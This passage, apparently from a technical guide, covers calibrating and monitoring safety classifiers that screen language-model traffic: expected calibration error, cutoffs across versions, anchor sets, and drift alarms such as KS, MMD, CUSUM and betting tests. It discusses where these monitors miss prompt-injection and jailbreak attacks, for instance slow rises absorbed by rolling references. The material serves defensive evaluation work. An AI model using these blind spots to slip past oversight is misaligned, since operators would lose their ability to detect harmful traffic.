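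Both formulas assume independent items, and 20 near-copies of one prompt provide little more information than a single copy, so the sample should cover many users, days and languages. When only a handful of items reach the cutoff, an exact binomial interval is safer than the approximation. In Berlin's test, 13 of 139,315 harmless items reached the cutoff, a rate of 0.0093% with an exact interval from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

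Reviewers can build a set of about 20,000 harmless items by checking only the ones the gate flags. In the worked example, a random sample of 20,000 conversations contains about 40 harmful ones, and the gate flags 36 of them along with 100 harmless ones. If reviewers check those 136 flags and remove the harmful conversations, the four harmful ones left in the sample hardly affect the false-positive rate. After an update, they have to check only the flags that are new.

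Harmful items are much harder to collect. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample would need 192,500 conversations to contain 385 of them. Most operators will have to use confirmed flags, user reports and attacks written by their own testers. Recall on the anchor set can therefore differ from recall on live traffic, and measuring recall on live traffic requires fresh labels. The worst choice is to take every harmful item from the gate's own flags, because the gate's recall on them is then 100% regardless of how many harmful items it misses in live traffic. The snapshot should record where each item came from.

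### Calibration and expected calibration error

A gate is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequency of harm, so that 80% of items scoring 0.80 are harmful. A calibration curve plots the harmful share of each band of scores against the band's mean score. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |h_b − s_b|

Here N is the number of items, n_b is the number in band b, h_b is the share of those items that are harmful, and s_b is their mean score. Many papers on guard models use a variant that compares the model's confidence in its verdict with the share of verdicts that are correct.

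Here is a small example with 1,000 items:

| Score band | Items | Mean score | Harmful share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 900 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 0.80 and above | 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.008 |

The ECE is low, at 0.025, even though scores at or above the 0.80 cutoff are 40 percentage points too high on average. Those items make up only 2% of the total, so their error adds just 0.008 to the ECE.

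Production traffic is even more lopsided. Suppose the 6,790 flagged conversations in the worked example have a mean score of 0.95. If 26.5% of them are harmful, the gap between the mean score and the harmful rate is 68.5 points. That gap adds less than half a point to the ECE. A broken gate that gave every conversation a score of zero would have an ECE of 0.2%, because only 0.2% of conversations are harmful.

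Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that the average error within a band is at most the overall error divided by the band's share of items. An ECE of 0.5% with a flag rate of 0.679% therefore still allows an error of up to 74 percentage points among flagged conversations. They also show that ECE is hard to estimate reliably from a finite sample. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, is easier to estimate and measures the largest weighted gap over any interval of scores. Like ECE, it gives rare items little weight, so the snapshot should list the gap among flagged items separately.

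The choice of bands matters too. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that estimates based on bands are biased, depend heavily on the number of bands, and can miss some kinds of error. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) describes the two standard choices as bands of equal width and bands with equal numbers of items. Ten bands with equal numbers would suit the worked example badly, because the top band would hold 100,000 conversations, of which the gate flags only 6,790. Putting a band edge exactly at the cutoff, with narrow bands on either side, would work better.

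Like Perspective's scores, a calibration curve drawn from the anchor set needs a correction for prevalence. If the set holds 400 harmful and 20,000 harmless items, a score band that is half harmful in the set would be only about 9% harmful in production, where harmful items are rarer.

### How well calibrated guard models are

The main study of this question, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024), tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard classified prompts well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

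Calibration also depended on which model wrote the responses. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another language model. Replacing the guarded model can therefore change the gate's calibration even if the gate stays the same.

New versions of a gate aren't reliably better calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that over the first three versions of Llama Guard, average ECE fell from 28.5% to 16.1% on prompts but rose slightly on responses, from 22.7% to 24.0%. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found that the fourth version had a higher ECE than the third on its datasets, at 12.7% against 9.5%. The third version's ECE ranged from 2.5% to 26.6% depending on the dataset. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), additional training cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. Each new version therefore needs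 its own calibration curve. These datasets contain a far higher proportion of harmful content than live traffic, so none of the percentages predicts a gate's ECE in production.

Operators can often improve calibration without retraining by using temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a single constant fitted on labelled data. It cut the ECE of one guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) from 4.3% to 1.5%. Temperature scaling changes the scores but not the ranking of items. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 0.67 (odds of 2 to 1). If an operator adds this step and keeps the cutoff at 0.80, the gate will flag only items whose original scores were well above 0.80.

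A gate that only compares scores with a cutoff can work well even if its scores aren't calibrated. Calibration matters more when someone reads a score as a probability, for instance to weigh the harm of a false flag against that of a miss.

### Frozen cutoffs on new data

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how cutoffs for three public detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads) perform when the data change. Biswas set each detector's cutoff at the 99th percentile of its scores for harmless items in one dataset, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of attack and other harmless text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The false-positive rate was 1% by design on the original data, but it reached 46% for one detector on harmless prompts that contained suspicious words.

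The detectors already missed 53% to 84% of attacks in the original dataset, so new data don't explain all of the misses. The cutoffs were also imprecise because each depended on about four of the 399 harmless items in that dataset.

Biswas also proves that m missed attacks with scores near zero can add at most m / N to the ECE of a dataset with N items. In the worked example, the 200 daily misses could add at most 0.02 points. One detector had an ECE of 6.2% on a mixed dataset and 90.7% on the attacks alone. Biswas presents this as a dangerous failure that went unseen despite a good overall value.

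The contrast is less informative than it looks. Only 60 of the 838 items were attacks, so a detector that scored everything at zero would have had an overall ECE of 7.2%, barely worse than 6.2%. The detector with the 90.7% error still caught 78% of those attacks, because its cutoff was only 0.004. Neither calibration figure can replace recall and the false-positive rate at the cutoff in use.

Biswas's fourth detector was a general language model prompted to judge each text. On one type of attack, it missed 80.5% of the attacks despite a ROC-AUC of 0.909. Its false-positive rate there was 0.1%, a tenth of the target, so the old cutoff had become too strict, and a new one could catch some of the missed attacks.

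### Moving a cutoff between versions

Before replacing a gate, the operator should score the same anchor set with both versions. Suppose the set includes 20,000 harmless items, and the old version flags 100 of them at its cutoff of 0.80. To keep the same false-positive rate, the operator sets the new version's cutoff at its 100th-highest score on those items, which is the 99.5th percentile. In this example, that score is 0.91.

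| | Old version at 0.80 | New version at 0.80 | New version at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless items flagged | 100 (0.5%) | 300 (1.5%) | 100 (0.5%) |
| Harmful items flagged | 360 (90%) | 372 (93%) | 336 (84%) |
| False flags per day | 4,990 | 14,970 | 4,990 |
| Misses per day | 200 | 140 | 320 |
| All flags per day | 6,790 | 16,830 | 6,670 |

Keeping the old cutoff would triple the false flags. Moving it to 0.91 prevents that, and the review queue looks almost the same as before the update, but misses rise by 60%. The 99.5th percentile is calculated without harmful items, and in this example the new version scores more of them below its highest-scoring harmless items.

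The operator can measure the drop in recall more precisely because both versions scored the same items. Suppose that, out of 400 harmful items, the new version catches 10 that the old one missed and misses 34 that the old one caught. Recall then drops by 6 points, with a 95% margin of about 3.2 points. The margin would be 4.6 points if each version had scored a separate set of 400. Reviewers should also read the 34 new misses, which may all be of one kind.

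*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a model reason before its verdict improves accuracy but can reduce recall at strict false-positive rates. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an extreme case in which a reasoning guard gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because its scores left almost nowhere to put a cutoff between 0 and 1.

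Tied scores cause problems even in less extreme cases. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026), a paper on screening cryptocurrency addresses, describes a cutoff that should have flagged about 13,100 addresses but flagged 281 because many had the same score. The snapshot should therefore record how many items the new cutoff actually flags.

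The same paper sets its cutoffs at a percentile of the scores of all addresses, not just harmless ones. It cautions that this method fixes the flag rate but leaves the false-positive rate unknown. In the worked example, a cutoff at the 99.5th percentile of all traffic would flag 5,000 conversations a day. If the operator recalculated the cutoff daily, the gate would still flag 5,000 after harmful attempts doubled.

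Berlin avoids changing cutoffs by converting each version's scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 means 0.1%. The worked example's target of 0.5% would be at about 0.36 in every version. On a public dataset of credit-card transactions, false-positive rates stayed within 2.3% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. The method assumes that harmless traffic stays much the same while attacks change, which is doubtful for a general assistant because its users constantly bring new topics. Berlin points out that recall needs a separate check here too.

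### Scheduled and triggered snapshots

A snapshot taken because of a planned change is the easiest to interpret, since the operator can change one component and hold the rest constant. Developers already run some checks when they plan a change. Anthropic, for example, tests every new model for safety, risk and bias before release. But an operator who takes snapshots only then will miss changes the company didn't plan, such as new topics or an unannounced update to a hosted gate.

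Scheduled snapshots can catch distribution shift. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines alarms for groups of accounts that try to copy a model by sending it many queries. Alarms with thresholds set on early weeks were meant to fire in 1% of weeks without an attack, but they fired in 12% of later attack-free weeks. Those later weeks contained more extreme users than any week in the calibration data. The thresholds apply to a whole week's traffic rather than single conversations, but a gate's cutoff also depends on a few extreme scores. The paper recommends calibrating on whole past weeks, because shuffling individual accounts breaks up the clusters and trends in real traffic. An operator who stores live scores should therefore keep complete weeks.

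An operator needs both kinds of snapshot, but not every snapshot has to be complete. Rescoring 20,400 anchor items every day would add about 2% to the scoring in the worked example and would reveal a silent update within a day. New labels cost much more, so collecting them monthly or quarterly is more realistic.

Some gates give different results even when nothing has changed. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that 2.5% of a reasoning guard's verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed when the guard wrote its reasoning again for the same inputs. For a gate like that, the first snapshot should include several runs of the same version, so the operator knows how much variation is normal.

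### Weaknesses of anchor sets

Anchor labels follow the policy in force when reviewers wrote them, so they become outdated when the policy changes. In the worked example, an anchor set with old labels would still show 90% recall after the new rule on electricity meters, although true recall had fallen to 60.2%. The stored responses in anchor items also become outdated when the guarded model changes. The operator should then keep the old responses for comparison and generate new ones from the same prompts.

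Anchor items can also leak into training. Suppose a gate misses 40 of 400 harmful anchor items and an engineer adds those 40 to the training data. If the next version catches 36 of them and still catches the other 360, measured recall rises to 99%, even if the gate is no better on live traffic. Training on paraphrases of anchor items can have the same effect. Public datasets are especially risky as anchors because an operator may be unable to check whether a model has already seen them. Lek and colleagues note that developers often train guard models on proprietary data.

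Finally, a frozen set contains no new kinds of harm. An anchor set of older jailbreaks would have given no warning of the machine-generated attacks that Piet and colleagues' retrained detector mostly missed. Synthetic examples only partly fill this gap. While running its classifier for nuclear-weapons questions, Anthropic found that real conversations often fall into gray areas that synthetic data don't capture well.

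An operator can replace a quarter of the calibration items at a time, since replacing them all at once would make new results impossible to compare with old ones. If the operator scores the outgoing and incoming items with the same gate version, any difference between the two groups comes from the items, and the operator can allow for it when comparing snapshots.

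## Setting alarms on score and embedding distributions

A drift alarm is a statistical test that fires when recent data differ from a reference by more than a set amount. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed language models as change-point detection, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1950s. The aim is to detect a change soon after it starts while keeping false alarms rare, but a more sensitive alarm usually produces more false alarms. Alarms on scores and embeddings need no labels, so an operator can run them on all traffic. They can't measure recall or the false-positive rate, which require labelled samples.

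### What to watch

| Signal | Changes it can reveal | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | More or fewer items at or above the cutoff | Movement below the cutoff, and opposite changes that cancel out |
| Score distribution | Movement anywhere in the scores, including just below the cutoff | New content that gets the same scores as the old |
| Embeddings | New topics, languages or document types, even if scores stay the same | Changes in policy, and small numbers of new harmful items |
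| Any of these within a subgroup | Local changes that the total dilutes | Changes spread thinly over every group |

The flag rate is the easiest signal to monitor and the closest to the gate's decisions, but it is an average, so opposite shifts in traffic can cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in credit scoring. If one characteristic of a bank's customers shifts toward higher risk and another toward lower risk, the average predicted default rate can stay the same. In a gate, an influx of nursing students could offset a fall in violent fiction and leave the flag rate at 0.679%.

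Monitoring subgroups separately makes it easier to detect shifts that are diluted in the total. Suppose harmful attempts double in only one language, which makes up 2% of the traffic in the worked example. Total flags rise by about 36 a day, from 6,790 to 6,826, which is less than half the standard error of the daily count (about 82). Flags within that language rise from 136 to 172, which is about three standard errors of that language's daily count.

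Each subgroup adds another test that can raise a false alarm by chance, and DataEval offers two corrections for this. Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm across all the tests. In its simplest form, it divides the permitted probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. False discovery rate correction limits the share of alarms that are false. It is less strict and suits an operator who wants to find out which groups have changed.

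Embeddings aren't always available, because a hosted gate may return only scores. The operator can compute embeddings with a different model, but these may not reflect the features the gate uses.

### The reference and the window

The natural reference is the set of live scores in the calibration snapshot. If the operator keeps it fixed, slow changes accumulate until they are large enough to detect, but harmless changes accumulate too. A rolling reference, such as the previous week, adapts to harmless change but can also absorb a slow rise in harm. A flag rate that grew by 1% of its value each week would double in about 70 weeks, but a comparison with the previous week would only ever show a 1% increase. An operator can run one alarm against a fixed reference and another against a rolling one.

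A rolling reference can also absorb attack data. Sandoval and Topcu simulated five sequences of attack campaigns and added each campaign to the reference after their system had adapted to it. In two of the sequences, a later campaign set off no alarm. By then, attack data made up 54% of one reference and 43% of the other.

The reference also has to be large enough. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) gradually mixed paraphrased harmful prompts into harmless ones until the paraphrases made up 30% of the stream. The same type of test detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with a reference of 100 scores, and in all 10 with a reference of 500.

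Traffic at 3 a.m. differs from traffic at noon, so hourly data should be compared with a reference from the same hour and weekday. After a planned update to the gate, the operator should start a new reference. Otherwise the update will keep triggering the alarm.

The window is the stretch of recent traffic used in each comparison. After an abrupt change, a short window fills quickly with new data, but a long one can reveal smaller changes. In the worked example, 1,000 conversations arrive in about 86 seconds and contain about seven flags, too few to measure a flag rate. A window of 100,000 takes 2.4 hours and contains about 679 flags, with a standard error of 26.

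### Population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their customers still resemble the ones in the data behind a credit model. To apply it to a gate, the operator divides the scores into k bands. If q_j is the share of reference items in band j and P_j is the share of recent items, then

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change and anything higher means a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues criticise the rule because its thresholds don't depend on the sample size or the number of bands. When nothing has changed and the reference is fixed, the number of recent items times the PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of bands. With ten bands and 100 items, chance alone pushes the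 PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time. With the same bands and a million items, a PSI of 0.00002 would be statistically significant.

The index becomes infinite if a band is empty in only one of the two samples, which can easily happen in a narrow band of very high scores. It also ignores the order of the bands, so scores moving from the lowest band to the second-lowest can count as much as scores moving to the highest.

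An alternative in the same review is the largest relative change in any band, |P_j − q_j| / q_j, which gives rare bands more weight. If harmful attempts double in the worked example, the share of items at or above the cutoff rises by 26% of its old value. But small bands fluctuate a lot in relative terms, so using many of them produces false alarms.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bands. For every score s, it compares the share of items scoring s or lower in the two samples and takes the largest gap:

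D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

For large samples of n and m independent items, a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm fires when

D > 1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is a good general test for changes that affect much of the traffic. DataEval describes it as most sensitive near the centre of the distribution and less so in the tails, which is a drawback for a gate that flags only the top 0.679%. The share of items below the median varies randomly about six times as much as the share above the cutoff, and the alarm level has to allow for the larger variation. The Anderson-Darling test gives the tails more weight, but may respond to noise there that doesn't affect the gate's performance.

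The KS statistic, D, also doesn't measure how far scores move. D can be the same whether 5% of items rise from 0.10 to 0.11 or from 0.10 to 0.90, although only the larger move takes them over the cutoff.

With large samples, the test detects differences too small to matter. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%. One of DataEval's other detectors avoids this by treating every batch of more than 75 items as if it had 75, so it fires only if the mean moves by at least about 0.2 standard deviations. This cap would be dangerous in a safety gate. Even if harmful items scored ten standard deviations above harmless ones, doubling their prevalence from 0.2% to 0.4% would move the mean score by only 0.02 standard deviations.

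### Maximum mean discrepancy

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and testing each one separately would miss changes in how they vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two items, often the Gaussian kernel

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The kernel also defines a feature space in which each distribution has a mean, and MMD is the distance between the two means. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of its square, which amounts to

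MMD² ≈ average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different items from the reference, and y and y′ are different items from the recent window. If the two samples come from the same distribution, items are as similar across samples as within them, and the estimate is close to zero. To set the alarm level, software pools the samples, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates MMD for each split.

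With a Gaussian kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but with limited data the result depends heavily on σ. If σ is too small, almost all items look unrelated, and if it is too large, they all look alike. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) reports that tests of this type lose power in high dimensions. The number of comparisons also rises with the square of the sample size, from about two million for two windows of 1,000 items to about two trillion for two full days of traffic in the worked example.

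MMD is also poor at detecting rare harm. If the prevalence of harmful items doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, the mean shifts by only 0.002 times the difference between the harmful and harmless means. Squaring reduces that factor to 0.000004, so random variation would normally hide the shift.

A simpler alternative for embeddings is to train a classifier to distinguish recent items from reference items. If its ROC-AUC on held-out items stays near 0.5, the classifier has found no difference.

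### When prevalence doubles

In the worked example, a doubling of prevalence changes the share of items below any score s by

(0.004 − 0.002) × (F_harmful(s) − F_harmless(s))

The term in the second bracket can't exceed 1 in size, so the true KS distance can't exceed 0.002, however well the gate separates harmful from harmless items. With 1,000 conversations in each window, the alarm triggers only at a distance of about 0.061 or more. Lowering the alarm level to 0.002 would take about 922,000 conversations per window.

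The PSI does no better with the rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.1. No band's share can more than double, so the index can't exceed 0.002 × ln 2, or about 0.0014.

A direct test of the flag rate does much better. The rate rises from 0.679% to 0.858%, a difference of 0.179 percentage points. This equals three standard errors when

n = 3² × 0.00679 × 0.99321 / 0.00179² ≈ 19,000

In 27 minutes, 19,000 conversations arrive. With that many, the test has only about an even chance of detecting the change. A 95% chance requires about 49,000 conversations.

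| Test | Largest expected change | Alarm level | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI with the usual rule | 0.0014 | 0.1 | No number is enough |
| KS distance, two equal windows | 0.002 | 0.061 with 1,000 in each | About 922,000 in each |
| Flag rate against a known baseline | 0.179 points | Three standard errors | About 19,000 |

These figures assume that the flag rate is otherwise constant, but real traffic has daily and weekly cycles. Suppose the daily count of flags normally varies with a standard deviation of 10%, or about 680 flags. The doubling adds 1,790, which is 2.6 standard deviations, so an alarm set at three would probably not fire on the first day. Collecting more conversations on the same day wouldn't help. The operator has to account for some of the normal variation, for example by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

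### Repeated looks

If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run and an operator runs it every hour on separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. For the same reason, a gate is more likely to flag a harmless task when it checks the task many times.

A stricter significance level reduces false alarms. If the flag rate has to exceed its baseline by three standard errors, an hourly test produces about one false alarm a month. But with 50 subgroups, the same rule would produce about 1.6 a day. Sliding windows complicate the calculation because consecutive windows share most of their items, so their results aren't independent.

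### Alarm levels from quiet traffic

Operators can set the alarm level more reliably by running the whole monitor on past traffic with no known incident. They divide this traffic into periods, such as weeks, and record the highest value of the statistic in each. An alarm level at the 95th percentile of these maxima should produce a false alarm in about one in 20 weeks without an incident. This method automatically accounts for overlapping windows, daily cycles and the number of times the monitor checks the statistic.

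An operator without enough history can set the alarm threshold by simulation. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw random samples from the reference shares, each the same size as the current sample, calculate the statistic for each, and use a high percentile of the results as the threshold. Their simulation assumes that items are independent, so it leaves out cycles and bursts of related requests.

The drift-free traffic used to calibrate an alarm has to resemble the traffic that follows. Sandoval and Topcu tested an existing method that counts low-confidence predictions. Such predictions made up 6.1% of the calibration data and 7.3% of later traffic that contained no drift, and the alarm fired in all 90 drift-free runs.

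Setting an alarm threshold that rarely triggers falsely also requires a long history of data. A year has only 52 weekly maxima, and any threshold near the top of that range depends on two or three of them. If the supposedly quiet weeks contained an undetected attack, the threshold will be too high.

### CUSUM

A windowed test discards old data, so it can miss a small change that lasts for a long time. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence instead:

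S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t)

For each new conversation, ℓ_t is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is after the change than before. When the alarm is set to detect a doubling of prevalence, a flagged conversation adds ln(0.00858 / 0.00679), or 0.234, to the sum, and one that passes subtracts 0.0018. In normal traffic the sum drifts back toward zero. After the doubling it rises by an average of 0.00022 per conversation.

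An alarm level of 8.7 gives about one false alarm per 30 million conversations, or one a month, by a standard approximation. After the doubling begins, the sum takes about 35,000 conversations, or 50 minutes, to reach that level. An hourly test with a similar false-alarm rate takes about 75 minutes on average to detect the doubling.

This sensitivity to small, lasting changes makes daily cycles a problem. Any flag rate above about 0.765% makes the sum climb. If the rate normally rises to 0.80% in the evening, CUSUM will give a false alarm after about two hours unless the baseline varies with the time of day.

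An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also detects small, lasting changes. It averages all past scores but gives recent ones more weight.

### Betting tests and Ville's inequality

Operators can also use a test that limits false alarms however often they look. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the flag rate has risen. After each conversation, the gambler's wealth becomes

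W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t × (x_t − μ₀))

Here x_t is 1 if the gate flags the conversation and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the baseline flag rate, and λ_t is the size of the bet. The gambler has to choose λ_t before seeing x_t and can't bet more than the wealth available. If the expected flag rate is still μ₀, given everything that came before, every bet is fair and wealth doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then says

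P(W_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 1%, the alarm fires when wealth reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole test, not 1% per check. In the worked example, the best constant bet against a doubling of prevalence is about 0.265. Each flag multiplies wealth by 1.264, and each pass multiplies it by 0.9982. If the doubling is present from the start, wealth reaches 100 after about 21,000 conversations.

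If the change comes later, the test can be much slower. A gambler who makes that constant bet for one quiet day before the doubling loses nearly everything, and would then need most of another day to win it back. Bets that adapt to recent data reduce the loss. The operator can also keep starting new tests, but must then divide the permitted false-alarm probability among them.

Leong tried 50 overlapping tests of this kind, one started at each step, with the same settings for four classifiers. At most 1% of the 200 quiet streams for each classifier had a false alarm, but detection was weaker for some classifiers. In one simulation on Llama Guard 3, with 20% of the traffic shifted, the overlapping tests detected 13% of the changes and KS detected 97%. The streams were much longer than 50 items, so the theoretical guarantee didn't cover them.

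The false-alarm bound from Ville's inequality also holds only if the baseline is correct. In Leong's simulations of a single betting test, false-alarm rates were at most 0.8% with a known baseline and 1.0% to 4.5% with one estimated from 500 scores. A daily cycle in the flag rate can also raise false alarms, because a test that bets on more flags will gain wealth every evening.

### Leong's test of four safety classifiers

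Leong ran the most detailed test of drift alarms on safety classifiers. It covered two small classifiers with 86 million parameters each, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two large guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Leong tested each model on five kinds of shift: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. Each combination of model and shift was tested with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, making 800 runs in total.

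Each run consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The first 100 or 200 scores were a frozen reference, and a sliding window of the same size followed the stream. Leong took the largest KS distance in each of 50 quiet streams and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those values. A run counted as a success only if the alarm fired after the shift began and stayed silent on a paired quiet stream.

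By this measure, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It eventually fired in every run, so the other 106 failed only because of false alarms. The alarm fired before the shift in 68 of them and on the quiet stream in 45, including seven where it did both. The mean delay in successful runs was 39.7 items with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The mean varied widely by classifier and shift, from 23.5 items for jailbreaks with DeBERTa to 93.9 for Singlish with Llama Guard 3.

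These delays are short because the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero in the reference to nearly 100% in the shifted data. Leong stresses that the experiment measured detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

The false-alarm rates would also be a problem in a busy deployment. They ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa per quiet stream of 500 prompts. The gate in the worked example handles 500 conversations in 43 seconds, so monitoring all its traffic at those rates would produce roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day. An operator would have to monitor a small sample or set a much higher alarm level.

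In a separate simulation, Leong mixed smaller shares of shifted scores into a stream. KS reached 80% detection only when shifted scores made up at least 20% of the traffic, with a delay of 365 items. CUSUM and EWMA reached 80% detection at a 4% share, after about 930 and 920 items, but that share is still 20 times the total prevalence in the worked example. The simulation also used artificial scores based on one classifier, and each test started exactly when the shift did.

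In the test most relevant to production, Leong combined harmless traffic from five sources, including ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations. DeBERTa's KS false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, which supports setting alarm levels on the operator's own traffic instead of a clean dataset. The mixture was easier than real traffic because Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative ones.

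It isn't clear how well CUSUM works on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong didn't resolve the conflict and makes no claim about CUSUM's reliability on such traffic.

MMD on embeddings detected the shift in all 120 of Leong's runs, as soon as the window contained only shifted prompts. Its false-alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, based on only 30 windows without a shift per classifier. The prevalence of harmful prompts again jumped to nearly 100%, so these results don't show that MMD can detect a small rise.

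### Monitoring probable errors

Sandoval and Topcu monitor how often the gate is probably wrong, rather than its scores. They train probes on the gate's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict agrees with the operator's policy. The monitor counts items whose estimate falls below 0.5 or below 0.95, with separate counters for passed and blocked items. It adds up the evidence that each count has increased, much as CUSUM does. Training the probes requires labelled examples and access to the gate's internals, but the monitor runs without labels.

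They tested it on Llama Guard 3 with ten harm categories they had left out of the probes' training. After 2,000 items of normal traffic, the share of attack items rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. They did ten runs per category, 100 in total, and compared the results with a KS test on the gate's scores.

| | Error-estimate monitor | KS on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
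| Median attack rate at first alarm | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| False alarms in quiet runs | 14 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

At this rate of increase, a rise from 11.5% to 13.4% takes about 1,200 items. The error-estimate monitor was faster than KS but gave more false alarms. Sandoval and Topcu calibrated both to allow false alarms in up to 30% of quiet runs, but KS gave none. A lower alarm level might have made KS just as fast, so the experiment doesn't show that error estimates are the better signal. The 90 quiet runs were also variations on a single stream, which makes both false-alarm rates less certain.

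An attack rate of 11.5% would mean 115,000 attack items a day in the worked example, compared with the usual 2,000 harmful conversations. Both monitors would catch an increase that large, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would catch a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%.

### DriftGuard's five monitors

An operator can also run several different alarms and investigate if any of them fires. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, do this for toxic comments, using an alarm to trigger retraining. Their system has five monitors:

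- Global drift compares how often short character sequences occur in the old and new text, using Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions.
- Identity harm is the change in the share of comments annotated as attacks on an identity group.
- Uncertainty is the change in the classifier's mean entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. Entropy is highest when p = 0.5.
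- Toxic risk is the change in the mean of p.
- False-negative risk is the change in the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier misses.

Xin and colleagues tested the monitors in two settings. In the first, they trained a classifier on comments from before 2017 in the Civil Comments dataset and applied it to comments from 2017. In the second, they trained a classifier on a different set of comments and applied it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult for classifiers.

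| Monitor | Alarm level | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global drift | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity harm | 0.005 | 0.033 (alarm) | No annotations |
| Uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.219 (alarm) |
| Toxic risk | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.141 (alarm) |
| False-negative risk | 0.005 | 0.012 (alarm) | 0.131 (alarm) |

Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring global drift alone can miss changes that matter for safety. The Civil Comments result supports this, but both monitors that fired there depend on annotations or labels. The three that an operator could run on unlabelled traffic did not fire, even though missed toxic comments rose by 1.2% of all comments. For live use, they suggest replacing immediate labels with delayed reviews or weaker signals, but they tested the system only on stored data.

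On DynaHate, global drift was just below its alarm level, so a level of 0.27 would have reversed the result. Xin and colleagues say the choice of levels depends on the operator's tolerance for risk. They don't report how often the five monitors would fire on traffic that hasn't shifted, and an alarm that fires when any one of them does will have more false alarms than any single monitor.

DataEval notes that uncertainty monitors don't respond to changes that leave the model's confidence unaffected, which avoids some pointless alarms. But they can also miss errors that the model makes with high confidence, as the mean confidence did in the simulated collapse.

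### What an alarm proves, and what silence proves

An alarm is evidence that recent data differ from the reference, and that evidence is stronger when real changes are more common. If a monitor raises one false alarm a month and detects one real change every three months, only a quarter of its alarms reflect real changes.

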